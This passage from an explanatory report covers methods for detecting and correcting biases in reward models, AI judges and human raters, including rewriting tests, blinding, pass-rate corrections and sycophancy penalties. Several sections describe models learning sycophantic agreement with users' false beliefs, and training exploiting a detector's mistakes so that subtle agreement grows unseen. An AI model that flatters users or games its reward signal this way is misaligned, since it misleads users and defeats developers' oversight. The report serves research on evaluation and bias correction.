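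| Version | Starts with a vowel | Misspelled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

An opening vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate, zero, because GPT-4o has cleaned up both. As Reber and colleagues misspelled more words, the error from the single rewrite grew, but the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero.

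The method is sure to work only if two assumptions hold. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption may fail for length, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. Those changes would not cancel, and they would probably make a preference for length look larger than it is.

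Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests, and they think much of the reported length bias may come from such comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting to compare reward models and AI judges with people. The models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, a mild preference compared with the 89.5% for lists.

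*DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the surface of the preferred answer and checks whether the answer's lead over the rejected one in the reward model's score shrinks or disappears. If the lead shrinks from 3 points to 2, the model still ranks the pair correctly, but if it falls below zero, the bias has reversed the ranking.

Testing a feature by both adding and removing it guards against explanations that only sound right. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest why a reward model had scored one answer above another. A suggestion passed if adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowered that answer's score. GPT-4o's suggestions passed 35–38% of the time, and those from models the team had trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. Some suggestions may have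 failed because the answers were rewritten badly, but reading two answers and guessing why one scored higher is clearly not enough.

### Assigning raters and instructions at random

A developer can test people for bias by changing what they see and randomly assigning who sees which version. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their responses larger than chance would explain comes from the version they saw. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study compared groups this way.

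A difference in ratings between two versions of a task is a bias only if both versions should lead to the same ratings. Two definitions of "helpful" may describe different quantities, in which case raters are right to respond to the change. Better tests change details that should not affect the rating, such as which response appears on the left, the direction of the rating scale, or the order of the questions about accuracy and style.

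Detecting a small bias takes a large experiment. Suppose a change to the form raises the share of raters who choose the warmer of two equally good answers from 50% to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about 4,400 independent ratings in each group. Ratings by the same person are not independent, so the number needed in practice is higher. A company that collects hundreds of thousands of comparisons could run such a test at almost no extra cost, while a study with 46 people per group would probably miss the effect.

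Developers can also assign items to raters at random. If one grader's essays average 6.1 points and another's 6.8, the second grader may be more lenient or may have received better essays. Randomly assigning enough essays leaves leniency as the only explanation, though the scores still do not show which grader is right. To test whether strain changes people's preferences, a company could similarly choose at random who works on distressing material, within limits that protect the raters, and then give everyone the same ordinary comparisons.

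### Hiding what raters should not use

Blinding prevents a bias by hiding the information that causes it, as the sealed envelope did at NIST. Developers can hide from raters which model wrote an answer, what other raters chose and which answer the company hopes will win. If they hide the information from only a random half of the raters, they can also measure how it affects the ratings.

Sycophancy is a good candidate. Half of the raters could see a user's full message, which asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that the user believes it does. The other half would see only the question. If a correct answer beats an agreeable wrong one 80% of the time among raters who see only the question, and 65% among those who also see the user's belief, the belief has cost the correct answer 15 points. Muscle does not turn into fat whatever the user thinks, so that loss is bias.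 (The percentages are invented.)

Raters need the same kind of information in other tasks. A good explanation for a child differs from one for a nurse, so a rater who cannot see who is asking will judge both badly. A developer also cannot hide a feature of the answer itself, such as its confident tone. Removing a model's name from an answer would not stop an AI judge from accepting a mistake that the judge would have made itself.

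### Where the principle fails

Changing an answer's style can also change its content, and so its quality, as with the hidden instructions to sound assertive. Some features should affect the score, such as the vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues added to answers, and a rater that ignored it would have been wrong. They needed human judgments to decide how a rater should respond to each change, and those judgments are also biased. The reward models chose flattering versions about as often as people did, so a developer who looked only at these overall rates would have seen no problem.

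A developer also has to suspect a bias before testing for it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to examine answers and their rewards, propose features that might raise the reward, and develop variations of the most promising ones. Rewriters from three companies then added and removed each feature, to make a false alarm from one rewriter's habits less likely. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred it and a trusted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not.

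The search found that a leading open reward model favored answers with three spaces between words, a bias few people would have thought to test for. A typing error in one sampled answer had led the language model to propose doubled words and then extra spacing. The reward model also scored answers about made-up events 2.5 points higher, on average, when they included invented details, although the judge preferred those versions in only 16% of pairs.

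The search produced candidates on only 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 held up on new prompts. It works poorly for features that are missing from the sampled answers or present in nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues also point out that a language model trained on the reward may never learn some of these biases, such as one involving triple spaces, because it would rarely write that way to begin with. *BiasScope* (2026) automates a similar search for biases in AI judges. Both searches depend on another model to propose what to test, and Wang and colleagues' search also depends on one to decide what should count as a fault, so they could miss a bias that all the models share.

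None of these changes exposes a false belief that all raters share. If everyone believes that muscle turns into fat, raters will prefer the wrong answer in either order, at either length, in any tone and under both versions of the form, even if they never see the user's opinion. The bias is the same before and after each change, so comparing the two sets of ratings cancels it out along with the true value. To expose it, someone has to check the claim itself, for instance by asking a physiologist.

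## How far can a known bias be corrected with a few trusted answers?

Developers can calibrate an AI judge with a few hundred answers that experts have labeled. They count the judge's errors on those answers, then allow for them in its verdicts on thousands of others.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a share θ of a model's answers are right, the judge passes

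pass rate = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ) = 0.30 + 0.60 × θ

If it passes 70% of the answers, then θ is (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 67%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (pass rate − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

FP and FN are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, so the denominator is J, the factor by which random verifier errors weaken training. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI judges. With the error rates above, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are right and too low when more are. It also understates progress, since a model that improves from 50% to 90% correct answers raises its pass rate only from 60% to 84%.

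Dividing by J to correct the bias also enlarges any mistake in the estimated error rates. With 200 trusted answers and unlimited verdicts from this judge, the 95% margin around the 67% is about 8 points either way. Ignoring the judge and counting the right answers among the 200 would give a margin of 6.5 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge whose two error rates are equal must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

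The formula also fails if the judge never flags the problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an AI judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge flags nothing, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the trusted answers differently. It measures how far the judge's average is off and subtracts the difference:

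estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate − experts' pass rate on the trusted sample)

If the judge passes 210 of the 300 answers that experts also graded, and the experts pass 200, the judge's pass rate is 3.3 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's 70% pass rate across all answers gives about 67%. PPI++, a refinement of this method, weights the judge's verdicts by how closely they track the experts'. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts.

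The table applies variance formulas to the judge above, assuming 200 randomly chosen trusted answers and unlimited verdicts. The formulas come from Lee and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.3 points |
| Experts alone | ±6.5 points |
| PPI | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 points |

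With PPI++, the 200 expert labels and the judge's verdicts together are at most about as informative as 320 expert labels alone, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair of models, as the trusted sample. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, intervals based on the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The trusted votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide by the usual formula, so these judges (J between 0.14 and 0.46) added little or nothing.

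Other researchers are trying to make weak judges more useful. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons, and trained a classifier to predict when the two would agree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference (PPI) to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

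### When the judge's errors change

PPI needs trusted answers that resemble the ones under test. Suppose a developer calibrates the judge on a set in which half the answers are right, and the judge passes 60% of the set, 10 points too many. The same judge then passes 78% of a better model's answers, of which 80% are right. PPI would subtract 10 points and give 68%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

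That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it estimated a judge's error rates from 164 trusted pairs of items from scientific reviews, then applied them to 65,704 pairs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where the assumption fails badly. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the same biology questions, and Gemma was right slightly more often. The judge, Mistral Large, was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

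| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++, separate trusted answers | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The raw verdicts favored the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the apparent gap. PPI++ favored the right model but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Checking for these problems requires trusted answers for every model, so sharing error rates reduces labeling much less than it first appears to.

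### A corrected average and a single patient

Even a perfect estimate of the pass rate does not show which verdicts are wrong. In the first example, the judge passes 70 of 100 answers, and about 10 of those 70 are wrong, but the formula can't identify them. Pulse oximeters have the same problem in a setting where clinicians base treatment on single readings.

Since oximeters read too high more often for Black patients, some clinicians have suggested subtracting the average difference from their readings. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli, 2022) tested this on 218,000 pairs of oximeter and blood-gas readings from American intensive care. The study counted an oximeter reading of 88% or less as an alarm for low oxygen, defined as a true saturation below 88%. For Black patients, it also tested raising the cutoff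 to 90%, which has the same effect as subtracting 2 points from every reading.

| | White patients | Black patients | Black patients, after subtracting 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen detected | 30% | 22% | 29.4% |
| False alarms among other patients | 2.5% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The correction nearly equalized detection but widened the gap in false alarms. Errors for Black patients are higher on average and more spread out, with 8.1% exceeding 10 points, compared with 4.9% for white patients. For Asian patients, subtracting one point brought both the detection and false-alarm rates close to those for white patients, but this result is based on far fewer readings.

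Patwari and colleagues suggest two reasons for the wider spread. Melanin weakens the light signal, which makes readings noisier, and the category "Black" covers a wide range of skin tones. Suppose the device is accurate for half of a group and reads 4 points high for the other half. Subtracting the average error of 2 points makes it read 2 points low for the first half and leaves it 2 points high for the second. The average error is now zero, but every reading is wrong. A developer who subtracts a grader's average leniency from every score has the same problem if the leniency varies from essay to essay.

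### Testing a correction before using it

The length correction that Xu and colleagues studied adjusts individual scores by subtracting an estimated bonus from every elaborated answer. Their main experiment, where elaboration was unrelated to quality, measured the share of the five best answers that each judge's ranking found. The correction raised that share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges, although only two of them had enough sets of answers for the gain to be statistically significant on its own. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 56% to 76%. The strongest judges already found all five answers, so the correction didn't improve their results. The share fell by 7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a mild bias toward short answers.

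The correction can do harm when longer answers really are better, and the judge's comparisons alone can't show whether they are. Xu and colleagues therefore propose checking both the original and corrected rankings against a few trusted comparisons, and using the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original does.

The test ran 6,000 times for each number of trusted comparisons, on 60 sets of answers. With five comparisons, it wrongly allowed the correction twice. With ten or more it never did, although 60 sets are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. But when the correction would have helped, the test allowed it only 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% with 40. With 40 comparisons, the ranking then found 76% of the best answers, compared with 85% if the developer had always applied the correction.

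With more trusted labels, a developer can fit the correction to them directly. Xu and colleagues did this with LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one group of pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, but barely changed on ordinary pairs.

### The smallest penalty for agreement

A correction to a reward has to withstand training, which searches for whatever still scores well. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing a model's agreement with false beliefs:

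corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The penalty applies only to prompts that express such a belief. It follows from the covariance result for sycophancy:

λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its other answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points higher than the corrections, the penalty λ is 0.2. When scores are uneven, the right penalty depends on β, which sets how strongly training optimizes the reward. In the earlier example, agreeing answers all score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the rest score 3. The penalty is then 0.40 at a β of 0.5 and zero at a β of 2, because stronger optimization already favors the best corrections.

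Of all the ways to prevent agreement from increasing, this penalty changes the result of training the least. It does not remove existing agreement, so if 30% of the starting model's answers endorse the false belief, 30% still will after training. Using a single λ for all prompts is more practical, but then the guarantee holds only on average.

The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user, and that training may exploit a detector's mistakes. Suppose that 20% of the starting answers agree openly, 10% agree subtly and 70% correct the user. Both kinds of agreement score 0.2 points higher than corrections, β is 10, and the detector catches only open agreement. If the developer calculates the penalty from the detector's output, open agreement stays at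 20% as intended, but subtle agreement grows from 10% to 41% without changing the detector's output.

The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. If the penalty were applied to every prompt, it would discourage a model from agreeing with a user who correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

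### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution. In their length-penalty experiment, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words) as the penalty increased. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Sycophancy and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

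Lamparth and colleagues prove that a benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't be relied on to reveal such a shift. They construct four cases with the same reward, correction and benchmark, which differ only in the starting model. Every score computed from the benchmark is identical across the four cases, even one that uses the true quality of each answer. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second, quality improves but another bias grows. In the third, another bias grows without any gain in quality, and in the fourth, the correction goes too far and makes the answers worse. The benchmark misses these differences because training changes which answers the model gives, and the benchmark contains none of the new ones.

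They also retested a published method for removing length bias. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But developers use rewards to choose between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four leading reward models ended up favoring shorter answers. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction. On a set of mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy with one of the reward models fell by 3.6 points.

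Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against both the original and the corrected reward, with at least two starting models, and comparing the resulting answers. Developers should measure true quality and track length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the correction targets only one of them. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reports enough to show that one bias disappeared without another growing. Even the full procedure covers only the features that someone chose to track. It also requires new trusted labels, because a judge's error rates on the old model's answers may not hold for the new model's.

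### Who supplies the trusted answers?

All these methods assume the trusted answers are correct. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth, so their formula estimates the share of answers that people would accept. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and experts accept all of those and a quarter of the wrong ones. The experts will accept 70% of the answers, and a correction based on their labels will also converge on 70%.

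A useful correction can look harmful if the trusted answers share the bias it removes. Xu and colleagues tried their length correction on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. The corrected ranking found 52% of GPT-4's top two answers, down from 58% without the correction. GPT-4 favors detailed answers, so it's unclear from this result whether the longer answers were better or GPT-4 just preferred them. A test that used GPT-4's comparisons as the trusted answers would probably have rejected the correction in either case.

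Some trusted answers do not depend on anyone's opinion. A blood-gas analyzer can check an oximeter, and hospital records show which patients died. Xu and colleagues knew the quality of their answers because they assembled them from true and false statements. Most advice has no such reference, and giving people more time may not provide one. The freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers were no more accurate than GPT-4.

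If a task is beyond every available expert, a developer cannot draw a trusted sample. The developer can instead measure a judge on easier tasks and assume that its error rates stay the same on harder ones. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge's error rates differed even between two models answering the same questions.
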